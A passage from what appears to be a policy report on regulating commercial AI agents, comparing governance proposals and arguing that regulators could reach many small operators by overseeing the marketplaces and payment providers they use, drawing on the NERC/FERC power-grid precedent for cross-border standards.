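| Paris Call | Only the signatories | Only alerts about serious incidents | Six countries support it, without enforcement |
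| CEPA's proposal | No, only developers | No specific provision | It depends on US law |
| Hassabis's proposal | No, only developers | Only behaviour that tests of a model can reveal | It could control access to the US market |
| Cato's proposal | Mainly developers | It could, if one body specialised in agent transactions | It depends on US agencies |

### Reaching operators and crossing borders

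A regulator could oversee the marketplaces and payment providers that many agents use, and require them to pass certain duties on by contract. This would be more practical than auditing every café chain every three years, and unlike a size threshold such as NERC's, it wouldn't miss the combined risk from small operators that run the same model. If four marketplaces had 5,000 members each, the regulator could reach 20,000 operators by auditing four companies. It could also penalise a marketplace for neglecting its own duties, which the members can't easily do.

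The law could start with a few duties for which failure is expensive and compliance is easy to check, such as telling the payment provider when an order is suspended. Marketplaces could try the rest voluntarily to show which rules are worth enforcing. This should take less than the 39 years the power companies needed, because a marketplace can change its order form in a day.

National borders would still be a problem. FERC has no authority over the Canadian part of the North American grid, so Canadian provinces make NERC's standards binding under their own laws, sometimes with changes. Governments could do the same with a common set of duties for agents, each enforcing them against the marketplaces in its territory. Nguyen and colleagues warn that allies will be reluctant to accept standards from a body funded by American industry, and recommend reserving seats for them from the start. Even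 then, an order from a country that had not adopted the duties would be covered only by whatever contract the two companies had signed.
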